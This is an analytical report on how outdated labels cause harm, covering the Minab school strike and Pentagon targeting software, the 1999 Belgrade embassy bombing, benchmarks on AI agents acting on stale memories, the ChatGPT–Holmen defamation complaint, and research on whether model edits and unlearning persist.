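The best chance to correct the entry came shortly before the war. In July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development software and repeatedly prompted users to verify the intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. In a follow-up for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen writes that two of the network's sources said the commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

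On this account, the commanders knew the information was old, though there is no public evidence that they knew the building was a school. The warnings gave them reason to check the information, which would not have taken long. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

If commanders had left the Minab building off the first day's list until someone checked it, they would have risked little more than a delay in hitting one part of a base. Attackers do have reasons to hurry, since a first strike depends on surprise, and people and weapons may move while analysts recheck a site. Those reasons are strong for a missile launcher on a truck but much weaker for a building, which will be in the same place the next day.

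Checking the targets also looks manageable. The United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At half an hour each, 1,000 checks would take 500 hours, or one working week for 13 analysts. The half-hour is a guess, and difficult sites would take longer, but the administration had spent weeks planning the war, according to the senators who later demanded the Pentagon's findings.

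At this scale, a target list can be dangerous even if it goes out of date slowly. If only one in 1,000 of the buildings on a list changed from military to civilian use each year, about seven in every 1,000 would be civilian after seven years without checks.

Officers may have done some checking. Albergotti's sources said people would normally look over such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for computer analysis, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel. They did not know whether anyone had requested that analysis for Minab. CENTCOM reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

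### 28 February

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. When the news reached Minab, teachers started phoning parents to fetch their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they said their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions about ten minutes later.

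Just Security writes that three Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school compound between about 10:00 and 10:45, and that the second reportedly struck a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. Other accounts mention two missiles. AP counted at least five damaged buildings across the compound but could not establish how many weapons hit the school.

Sources also differ on the death toll. Airwars, a London group that documents civilian deaths, had identified 157 of the dead by the time of AP's report, about four months after the strike, including 123 children aged 13 or under and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. A UN mission also counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other totals come from O'Connor's Newsweek article, a letter from 25 senators published by the Office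 of Senator Schiff (2026), and Iranian state media as quoted by Cohen.

| Who gave the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars (identified by name) | 157 | 123 |
| UN mission | 157 | Not stated |
| Newsweek | 156 | 120 |
| US senators' letter | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

Airwars puts the death toll between 157 and 168. The Iranian figure of 168 children may result from a misunderstanding, since AP reports 168 as state media's count of all the dead. Airwars is the most reliable source for a minimum because it worked from names, but journalists could not reach the site and the families feared punishment for talking to foreigners.

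### Investigations that stayed inside the Pentagon

American military personnel reportedly knew within hours that they had hit a school, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Within a week, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. In March, the press reported that a preliminary inquiry had blamed outdated target data.

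In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, would normally review all the relevant images and intelligence. As of early July nobody had ordered this review. CNN's sources thought that leaders feared an embarrassing result, because a DIA assessment the year before had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the agency's director had then lost his job. Another US official gave CNN a different explanation, that a separate investigation by a general from outside CENTCOM was meant to replace the review. One of the earlier sources replied that the two could have run at the same time.

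The general submitted a report in April, and CENTCOM kept it. The official said further work was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". The senators set a deadline of 20 July for the full findings. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained what had happened less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

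Secrecy also limited what the military itself could learn. CENTCOM restricted interviews with those involved in the strike to a handful of officers, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used the information. American forces and their Israeli allies had hit 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. Without a sample check of those targets, nobody can say whether Minab was the only one based on a stale entry.

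### What Maven does with an old entry

Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main program for planning strikes. It combines satellite and drone images, radar data, intelligence reports and existing target lists on one screen. An officer can choose a target, match it with an aircraft or missile and calculate the fuel required. This takes minutes instead of hours or days. Maven can also suggest targets and help rank them. It supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus.

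None of this necessarily involves checking whether an entry is still true. An outdated label looks current when it is displayed on a new map. To find the Minab mistake, the software would have had to compare the label with recent pictures, the 2019 note or public sources, and then stop the plan or warn the user. The 2019 note was in an unconnected tool, so checking only the official target data would have missed it.

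Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the investigators found an over-reliance on Maven, and that some personnel had expected it to flag outdated data. Maven uses artificial intelligence and draws on more than 150 sources of data, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*, so a user might well assume that it would catch a building with the wrong label. To a user who thinks the software checks for age, the absence of a warning looks like a sign that the entry is current. A user of an old paper file would have had no such assurance and might have looked again.

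This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that software did give warnings and senior commanders bypassed them. The warnings may have appeared at an earlier stage, and the people who later worked in Maven may have seen only a list of approved targets. Or different people may have made different mistakes. The unreleased report may settle this. The answer matters because clearer warnings would help users who did not see any, but would do little about commanders who chose to ignore them.

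Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has a point, since the DIA classified the building and Palantir could not realistically have checked the site itself. But a software maker influences how clearly users see the age of an entry and whether they must confirm a recent check before continuing. If the military never asked for those features, it shares the blame for their absence. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

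### Humans, AI or both

Soon after the strike, many critics blamed AI. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who collect intelligence, examine satellite photos and compile target lists years before a war. They said the military mostly used AI at the time to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site already on a list. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

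Later reports give AI a larger role. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* had earlier described a preliminary CENTCOM assessment in which the school was on an AI-generated target list that humans had not adequately supervised. These accounts are compatible with Albergotti's if Maven picked an existing entry from the military's own data. In that case, people created the stale entry and left it uncorrected, and Maven contributed to the strike by recommending the site.

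IBTimes UK's September headline, "Pentagon Blames AI System", is therefore misleading. The outlet's own summary of the findings also includes outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who worked on civilian harm. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, but it doesn't show how much that person knew about the age of the data or how long they had to look at it.

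Speed is the stronger criticism of AI here. Lewis said that civilian deaths in his experience often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it copies what the military already does. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, has warned about people relying too much on machine outputs and cutting short their own review. He also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting profession had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. A shortage of specialists makes fast software more attractive and its mistakes harder to catch.

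In the published accounts, the mistake came from a label that was already in the database, not from Maven mistaking an image of the school for a barracks. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects is therefore a separate issue. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts.

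### The part played by Claude

Anthropic's language model Claude was built into Maven at the time of the strike. Albergotti says Claude scans and summarises relevant documents. The New York Times reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. NDTV gives a similar number for Maven as a whole, so the reports may have credited Claude with the whole system's output.

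No published evidence shows whether Claude processed the Minab entry. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in selecting the target. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reported that in June 2026 a US government legal brief revealed that the military had also used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, in Maven for operations against Iran.

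Even if Claude did summarise documents about the base, it could have mentioned the school only if one of those documents did, or if it could search other sources. Researchers have begun to test the separate question of whether language models notice that a fact they have been given may be out of date.

### Belgrade, 1999

The United States had made a similar mistake long before it used AI to choose targets. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away.

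George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the error to a congressional committee that July. An officer had the arms agency's street address and tried to work out its position from the numbering of nearby streets, but chose the wrong building. Other officials then checked the location against databases of places that American forces should not hit. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases still listed it at the old site, so the check did not reveal the mistake. Some US government employees had visited the new embassy, but nobody had asked them. An intelligence officer who doubted that the building was the arms agency told colleagues before the attack, but nobody stopped it.

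China did not accept that the bombing of its Belgrade embassy was an accident. According to Tenet, the arms agency had been entered at the wrong position and the embassy's entry was stale. In Minab, the stale entry was the one for the target itself. In both cases someone in the US government had the correct information, but the records used for the pre-strike check did not contain it. Just Security cites Belgrade as evidence that the danger of old target data was well known.

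In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) places Minab in a series of avoidable American strikes that includes the October 2015 strike on a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people. That history supports the account of Albergotti's sources, but it does not rule out that Maven contributed, because a tool can make an existing kind of mistake more frequent.

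### Checking before firing

Redress cannot work for a target list. The head teacher in Minab had no way of knowing about the database entry for the school, and no office would have accepted a complaint. Governments have good reason to keep these lists secret, since an enemy who could read them would move people and weapons out of the listed sites. After the strike, neither correcting the database nor compensating the families could undo the deaths.

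Telling a military about a protected site in advance helps only if the information reaches the people who fire. Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity that ran the Afghan hospital, had given American forces the coordinates of the hospital, which was on a no-strike list. The military's investigation found that the aircrew had taken off without the list.

Revalidation before the attack is therefore essential, and the law of war requires it. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Article 52 defines a military target by its role "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a building's former military use is not enough to make it a target. If planners doubt whether a school is being used for military purposes, they must presume that it is not. The United States has not joined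 the protocol, but Just Security explains that lawyers widely regard these rules as binding on every country. Under American doctrine, targeting officers should also confirm that a target's data is current rather than simply accept a database label.

What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Soldiers under fire may have only seconds to decide, but the Minab building was a fixed site visible in commercial satellite images, and the military had prepared its target list before the war. Just Security considers it hard to reconcile the use of such old data with a duty to do everything feasible, and the later report that warnings were bypassed makes it harder.

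A breach of the duty to verify is not automatically a war crime. Under the treaty of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has also not joined, prosecutors would have to show that someone intentionally attacked a civilian building. Just Security called this unlikely when only the preliminary findings were known. It considered a case under American military law more realistic, because negligent failure to perform a known duty is an offence there even if nobody meant to hit a school. The UN mission, however, found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A warning that data is old does not prove that a commander knew the building had become a school, so the dispute is partly about how much weight to give a risk that someone was told about and ignored.

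A legal duty to check targets does not ensure that the check is good. A military lawyer who reviewed the Minab plan using the DIA's label would have found a lawful target. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software should compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any contradictions to a human. The comparison would be useful because it brings in evidence from outside the military's own files. It would also produce false alarms, and an enemy might label a barracks as a school to protect it, so an analyst would still need to make the final decision.

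An expiry rule would be stricter. The target software could refuse to release coordinates for a fixed site unless an analyst had recorded a check against recent images in, say, the previous 30 days. The entry would stay in the database, so commanders could still attack a real base once an analyst had checked it. On the opening day of a war, thousands of lapsed entries could delay attacks that would save soldiers' lives, which is a reason to do the checks during planning and to allow exceptions for urgent threats. Each exception would have to be recorded with the name of the officer who approved it, or commanders could bypass the rule as easily as they reportedly bypassed the warnings.

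## AI agents that act on outdated memories

People created most of the labels described so far, but an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and carry out tasks on its own, can also create them. A customer service agent might note that an account looks fraudulent, then read the note weeks later and refuse a refund because of it. The same software then proposes, records and enforces the label, and nobody else may know that it exists.

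Researchers have only begun to measure how agents perform when such notes go out of date. Nearly all the tests concern personal assistants and facts about their users, such as where they live or how they commute. None covers a deployed list with legal effects, so the scores below are not error rates for watchlists or credit files. The kinds of failure are more likely than the scores to apply to those systems, because an agent handling credit disputes would probably store and search its notes in much the same way.

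### Where an agent keeps a label

Saved memories are short notes in ordinary language, which the software adds to the model's input when they seem relevant. Anyone with access can correct an error by finding every note that contains it and editing or deleting each one.

A document store holds longer material, such as case files, emails or a copy of a customer database. Software searches it for the passages that most resemble the question and gives those few to the model. Replacing an outdated document is simple, but an old email or a summary elsewhere in the store can still contain the old label.

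The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, also hold information about people and places. A fact in the weights has no separate entry that someone can delete. A developer can retrain the model or try to change the fact with specialised methods. The developer can also block certain answers or supply current information with each question, but this leaves the weights unchanged.

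### The STALE benchmark

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed test of outdated memory so far. Each of its 400 scenarios contains an early conversation that supports a fact about a user and a later one that only implies the fact is no longer true. Language models generated the conversations and experts reviewed them. The researchers then placed each pair among unrelated conversations, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments).

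In a direct conflict, an earlier and a later conversation concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. A user who lives in Seattle might later mention setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a knock-on conflict, a change in one fact undermines another. If a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg, advice that assumes a cycling commute no longer makes sense.

Every scenario comes with three questions, for 1,200 in total. In the cyclist's case, one asks directly whether the user still commutes by bike. Another presupposes the old fact by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The last requests a commuting plan for the week without mentioning the bike or the leg. In the table, the score for direct conflicts comes before the slash and the score for knock-on conflicts after it.

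| System | Recognising the change | Rejecting an outdated premise | Acting on the new facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
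| CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing systems, recognised 92% of the direct changes when asked about them, but rejected the outdated premise only 30% of the time when the question assumed it. This weakness matters at work, where requests often contain assumptions. For example, a clerk may tell an agent to write a refusal letter to "the customer with the fraud flag" when that flag is out of date.

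Chao and colleagues traced the errors of LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini. Its search returned the new information for 77.5% of the premise questions, but even when it did, LightMem answered wrong 99% of the time. The errors began when the new conversation arrived. LightMem found the outdated note in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those notes for change, so it corrected about 2% of outdated notes overall. The old and new facts then both remained in memory, much as the Minab school's old label and the analyst's 2019 note both remained in separate systems.

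CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, tries to settle the contradiction as soon as new information comes in. It works out what has changed and looks for older notes on that subject and on subjects the change might affect. For instance, a move to another city leads it to re-examine notes about commuting. A language model then decides whether to keep each old note, retire it, replace it or mark it as unresolved, and CUPMEM answers later questions only from what survives.

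With CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. The model improved most at rejecting outdated premises, and almost as much at recognising that facts had changed. It still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at acting on the new facts. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and better memory records may not help much if the model reading them plans poorly.

Some of the benchmark's answers are debatable. In one example, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. The benchmark takes this to mean that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday in Arizona. A sensible assistant might ask before changing its records, and an agent that changed a legal record on such evidence would be dangerous.

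### Newer models on the same scenarios

Developers have since replaced most of the models in the May test. In August, Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, ran all 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the answers, and Sonnet 5 scored 39.5%. This score doesn't show that Sonnet 5 is worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Gemini read each user's whole history and Sonnet 5 received only short excerpts. The search that chose those excerpts found both the old and the new statement in 58% of scenarios.

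Sun and He then added an audit of each draft answer, which raised the score to 73.6%. The usual way to check a draft is to list its claims and verify each one. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, this method found the outdated assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions but only 38% of answers to open-ended ones. An open-ended answer, such as a weekend plan, can depend on the user living in Seattle without naming the city. Their audit therefore also checks the draft against each item on a list of things that have changed.

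In *TRACE* (September 2026), Xiong, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the knock-on scenarios to involve a team of agents. One agent leaves, four others change the shared plans, and the first returns with its old notes. Their method, also called TRACE, compares each saved item with what happened during the absence before the agent may use it.

| Experiment | Model writing the answers | Without the added check | With it |
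|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and He, all scenarios | Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 73.6% |
| Xiong and colleagues, knock-on only | Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| Xiong and colleagues, knock-on only | Qwen3.5-122B | 28.3% | 52.3% |
| Xiong and colleagues, knock-on only | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.1% | 54.4% |

The two experiments can't be compared with each other or with the original. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% without any added check, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, averaged 46% on the knock-on scenarios in May. This suggests that the new format was easier. The gains within each row are better evidence.

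CUPMEM did even better on a subset that Xiong and colleagues ran with the Qwen model, scoring 80.6% against TRACE's 58.9%. This result gives independent support to a prototype that only its inventors had tested before. But CUPMEM used almost two million tokens per episode, about nine times as many as the simplest methods.

Models still recognise problems more reliably than they act on them. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conflicting memories that nobody could reconcile from the notes alone. The models were good at spotting the conflict but worse at lowering their confidence or asking the user. None of these experiments includes the strongest models now available, which may well score higher.

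### When the old and new versions turn up together

A search engine looks for text that resembles the question, and an outdated statement usually resembles it as closely as the current one does. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. An ordinary search put an outdated version first 53% of the time on the 468 facts kept for the final test.

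Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first in 92.5% of cases, but the old version usually remained among the results that the model read. Murshed compared two ways of keeping memory that returned the same first result for every question and differed only in the other results. When the results carried no dates, leaving old versions in the results lowered one model's accuracy by 29.5 percentage points and another's by 65.6.

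In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for the obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the newer and larger Qwen3-14B. All 50 wrong answers gave the obsolete value.

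This test may exaggerate the problem because its "updates" are invented and the obsolete facts are often true in the real world. One update names Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, replacing Pierre Beaumarchais, who did write it. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on its training and not on the older note. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they tested only two models from one family. Training would not reinforce an outdated fraud flag on an unknown customer in this way.

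An agent can correct an outdated memory by overwriting it, but it must first recognise that the old and new statements concern the same fact. In Murshed's test, matching on exact names scored 97.2% when every statement used the full name, but only 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "M. Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Software with a list of likely short forms scored 77.6%. Banks face the same difficulty when they look for sanctioned people under variant spellings. Conversely, an agent that mistakes two customers for the same person will overwrite one's record with the other's.

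### A cleared fraud flag

A hypothetical example shows how an outdated label can persist after it has been corrected. On 1 March, a shop's customer service agent reads a fraud team report about a customer and saves the note "account flagged for fraud". Two days later it saves a conclusion, "refuse refunds", as a separate note. The fraud team clears the customer on 20 March, and on 25 March the customer asks for a refund.

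Once the fraud team has cleared the customer, the flag in the agent's memory is out of date. Whether the customer gets the money then depends on that memory's safeguards and on whether the clearance is recorded there or only in the fraud team's own system.

| Safeguard | If the clearance reaches the agent | If it stays with the fraud team |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps: the newest note wins | Flag corrected, refund rule survives | Both survive |
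| Expiry 30 days after saving | Both survive until they expire | Both survive until they expire |
| Dependency tracking | Both corrected, if the agent recorded the link | Both survive |
| Fresh lookup before every refund | Both corrected | Both corrected |

Timestamps work well when one note is a newer version of another. In a test of direct updates in *TEPA* (2026), using the latest statement gave 89.0% correct answers, against 58.3% for a memory that kept everything. But "flag cleared" is not a newer version of "refuse refunds", so the refund rule stays. If the agent tidies its notes on 22 March and writes "not eligible for refunds", the new date even makes the rule look newer than the clearance. A cleared flag may also be an unusually hard update, because it returns the account to an earlier state. Such reversals were the hardest group in *EvalMem* (2026), a test of seven memory systems,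 with 47.3% correct.

Expiry has the advantage of working without any news from the fraud team. But it comes too late for this customer, because the flag lasts until 31 March and the rule until 2 April. The rule outlasts the flag because its 30 days started later, and the shop could prevent that by making each conclusion expire with the note it was based on. Expiry also deletes flags on real fraudsters. Xiong and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which a returning agent started with an empty memory. In their test of conflicting team discussions, starting empty eliminated every outdated item but also every valid one, while TRACE kept 93% to 98% of the valid items and rejected at least 98% of the outdated ones.

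Dependency tracking records that the refund rule came from the flag, so clearing the flag also puts the rule in doubt. It should record every reason for the rule, because the rule may still be justified if, for example, the customer also missed the deadline for returns. It must also cover the agent's effects on other systems. If the agent has had the payments system block the customer's card, correcting the agent's notes will not lift the block. To address the same problem in the Ibrahim case, Judge Alsup ordered officials to trace her record through every database that had received it.

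A fresh lookup means reading the fraud team's live record just before acting, and only this would find a clearance that never reached the agent. But an agent that sees only "refuse refunds" has no reason to check for fraud, so the shop has to require the check before every refund or attach the source to the rule. A lookup also won't help if the fraud team flagged the wrong customer and has not realised it, because the live record contains the same mistake. Expiry would delete the agent's copy of the flag, but the agent could save it again at the next lookup.

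### Recording what each memory came from

Dependency tracking dates from the 1970s, when AI researchers built "truth maintenance systems" that stored the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when a reason no longer held. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted dependency tracking to the notes that AI agents write in ordinary language.

PACMI links its notes in a graph and assigns each note one of four states. Suppose a fraud flag supports a belief that a customer is risky, and a refund rule uses that belief. When a notice arrives clearing the customer, a language model compares it with the existing notes and marks the flag as superseded. Fixed rules then follow the links, marking the belief as needing verification and the refund rule as historical only. The software is then less likely to retrieve the refund rule for a question about the present. PACMI also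 checks the question itself for outdated assumptions.

The researchers built 100 cases with a total of 300 questions on subjects such as work projects and finance. PACMI answered 99% correctly, with three errors, and the best rival method answered 90% correctly, with 29 errors. Both methods answered every question about the present and the past correctly, so the difference came entirely from questions with an outdated premise.

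PACMI also keeps the old text of each note. A method that let a language model rewrite notes in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because the rewriting had erased the answers. A shop that overwrote its fraud flags would struggle to explain in April why it had refused a refund in March.

These results are weaker evidence about derived rules than the headline score suggests. Wang and colleagues supplied the links between notes in advance, so the test does not show that an agent could work out the links or would remember to record them. When they switched off the step that follows the links, errors rose only from three to 11, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.057). Switching off the check for outdated premises had a much larger effect, raising errors on questions with such premises from three in 100 to 50 in 100. Each case had six old notes, and the model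 nearly always saw the new information along with most of them. An agent with thousands of notes might need the links much more, but nobody has shown that yet. PACMI also made four times as many extra model calls as its nearest rivals. The model that judged the answers came from the same family as the one that wrote them.

### ChatGPT and Arve Hjalmar Holmen

When a false claim comes from a model's weights, there may be no stored note to trace it to. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The Vienna privacy campaign group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025 (noyb, 2025).

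This case is closest to this report's category of entry errors, but it doesn't fit well because nobody recorded that Holmen was a murderer. The sentence may not have existed anywhere until the model generated it. The complaint documents a single conversation, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT generated the story or whether anyone else saw it.

European data protection law requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data. OpenAI sent Holmen a standard reply, according to the complaint. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output, train the model further so that it produces accurate results about him, and pay a fine.

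OpenAI took a different position in an earlier case, which noyb brought in 2024 over a wrong date of birth. It said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Blocking a name stops the false answer, but it may also stop true answers and answers about other people with the same name.

By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT no longer repeated the story about Holmen, a change noyb attributes to a newer version that searches the web. Looking up current information before answering is an improvement for him, but it is unclear whether the model would still invent something similar with search switched off.

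Ireland's data protection authority has taken the lead on the complaint, although noyb had argued that Norway should handle it because OpenAI's Irish office had no real control over the model. In November 2026, 20 months after the complaint was filed, noyb's case page still listed it as pending, and the last update in the page's log was from June 2025.

### Whether a changed fact stays changed

If regulators did order OpenAI to correct the weights, the correction might not last. Developers keep training a model after they release it, and customers often train it further for their own purposes, which is called fine-tuning. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, inserted new facts into several models with "knowledge editing" methods, which change selected weights directly. They then fine-tuned the models on unrelated material and tested whether the new facts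 remained.

Across 254 combinations of models, methods and settings, edits generally decayed. In one, the editing method AlphaEdit changed 1,000 facts in the model Llama 2 with a 93% success rate, which fell to 50% after a light form of fine-tuning. Results varied widely, though, and full fine-tuning barely affected 1,000 edits that another method had made to the model GPT-J. The models were all small by current standards, and edits lasted better in the larger ones, so the decay may be milder in a system like ChatGPT.

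"Unlearning" methods try to remove a fact instead of replacing it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned about 200 fictitious authors and made it forget ten of them. They then trained it further on harmless questions, none of which asked for the forgotten authors' full names. Training on questions that asked for other authors' full names brought the forgotten names back. Training on other facts about the forgotten authors did so much less, so the form of the sentence apparently mattered more than its topic. Rewording the questions about the ten authors in many ways before unlearning made the removal more durable.

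Compression can also undo unlearning. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and this rounding can erase the small adjustments that unlearning makes. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier study in which compression to four bits per weight recovered up to 83% of what a model had supposedly forgotten. The 2026 paper proposes concentrating the change in fewer weights so that each adjustment is too large to round away. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) offers another method that holds up better under compression.

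A developer who corrects a claim about someone like Holmen should therefore retest it after every later round of training or compression. The person concerned cannot, because they rarely know when the model has changed. Until corrections are more reliable, it is safer to keep labels with serious consequences out of the weights and have the model read them from a record that someone can correct.

### Agents as a cheap way to recheck records

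AI agents could also make old records much more accurate. List keepers often skip revalidation because it takes staff time. An agent could check every entry against other sources on a fixed schedule and pass the doubtful ones to a person. In tests of sanctions screening, language models have already proved useful for clearing false name matches.

Sun and He provide the best evidence on cost. Their audit cost about $0.34 per scenario and typically added five seconds to an answer. At that price, one pass through a watchlist of a million names would cost about $340,000, and checking TransUnion's 38 million disputed entries in 2021 would have cost about $13 million. But the audit only reread conversations that the assistant already had. Phoning a bank, requesting a court file or examining a satellite image could cost much more.

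Accuracy matters as much as price, because a check that wrongly flags good entries creates extra work. In a separate test by Sun and He, the audit caught 87.5% of 40 real changes and wrongly tried to correct seven of 237 cases in which nothing had changed. Suppose it performed equally well on a list of 10,000 entries, 100 of them stale. It would flag about 380 entries, of which only 88 (23%) would be stale. An agent should not delete entries on that basis. But the audit would be excellent for choosing which entries a person reviews, since the reviewer could find 88 of the 100 stale entries by reading fewer than 4% of the list.

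Those rates may not hold on harder material, since the audit did not improve accuracy on a set of 120 harder scenarios. In its most accurate setting, the audit also rewrote 80% of answers that had nothing wrong with them, mostly by adding unnecessary questions. A restricted setting cut that to 3% and lost little accuracy.

Some evidence also supports checking facts just before acting. *StateFuse* (2026) compared agents whose memory kept contradictory statements visible with agents whose memory kept only one version. All of them could verify a fact before acting. The agents that could see the contradiction made no confident mistakes, while the others made them in 40% of cases, presumably because they saw nothing to verify. This is compatible with the finding that old versions mislead models. Software should hide the old version when it knows which one is current, and otherwise show both and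 require a lookup.

The usefulness of rechecking depends on what the agent can look up. An agent that rereads a watchlist file will tend to reach the same conclusion as the officials who wrote it, however little effort that takes. In the Minab case, an agent would have needed access to the analyst's note or to Iranian business listings to have a good reason to stop and ask.
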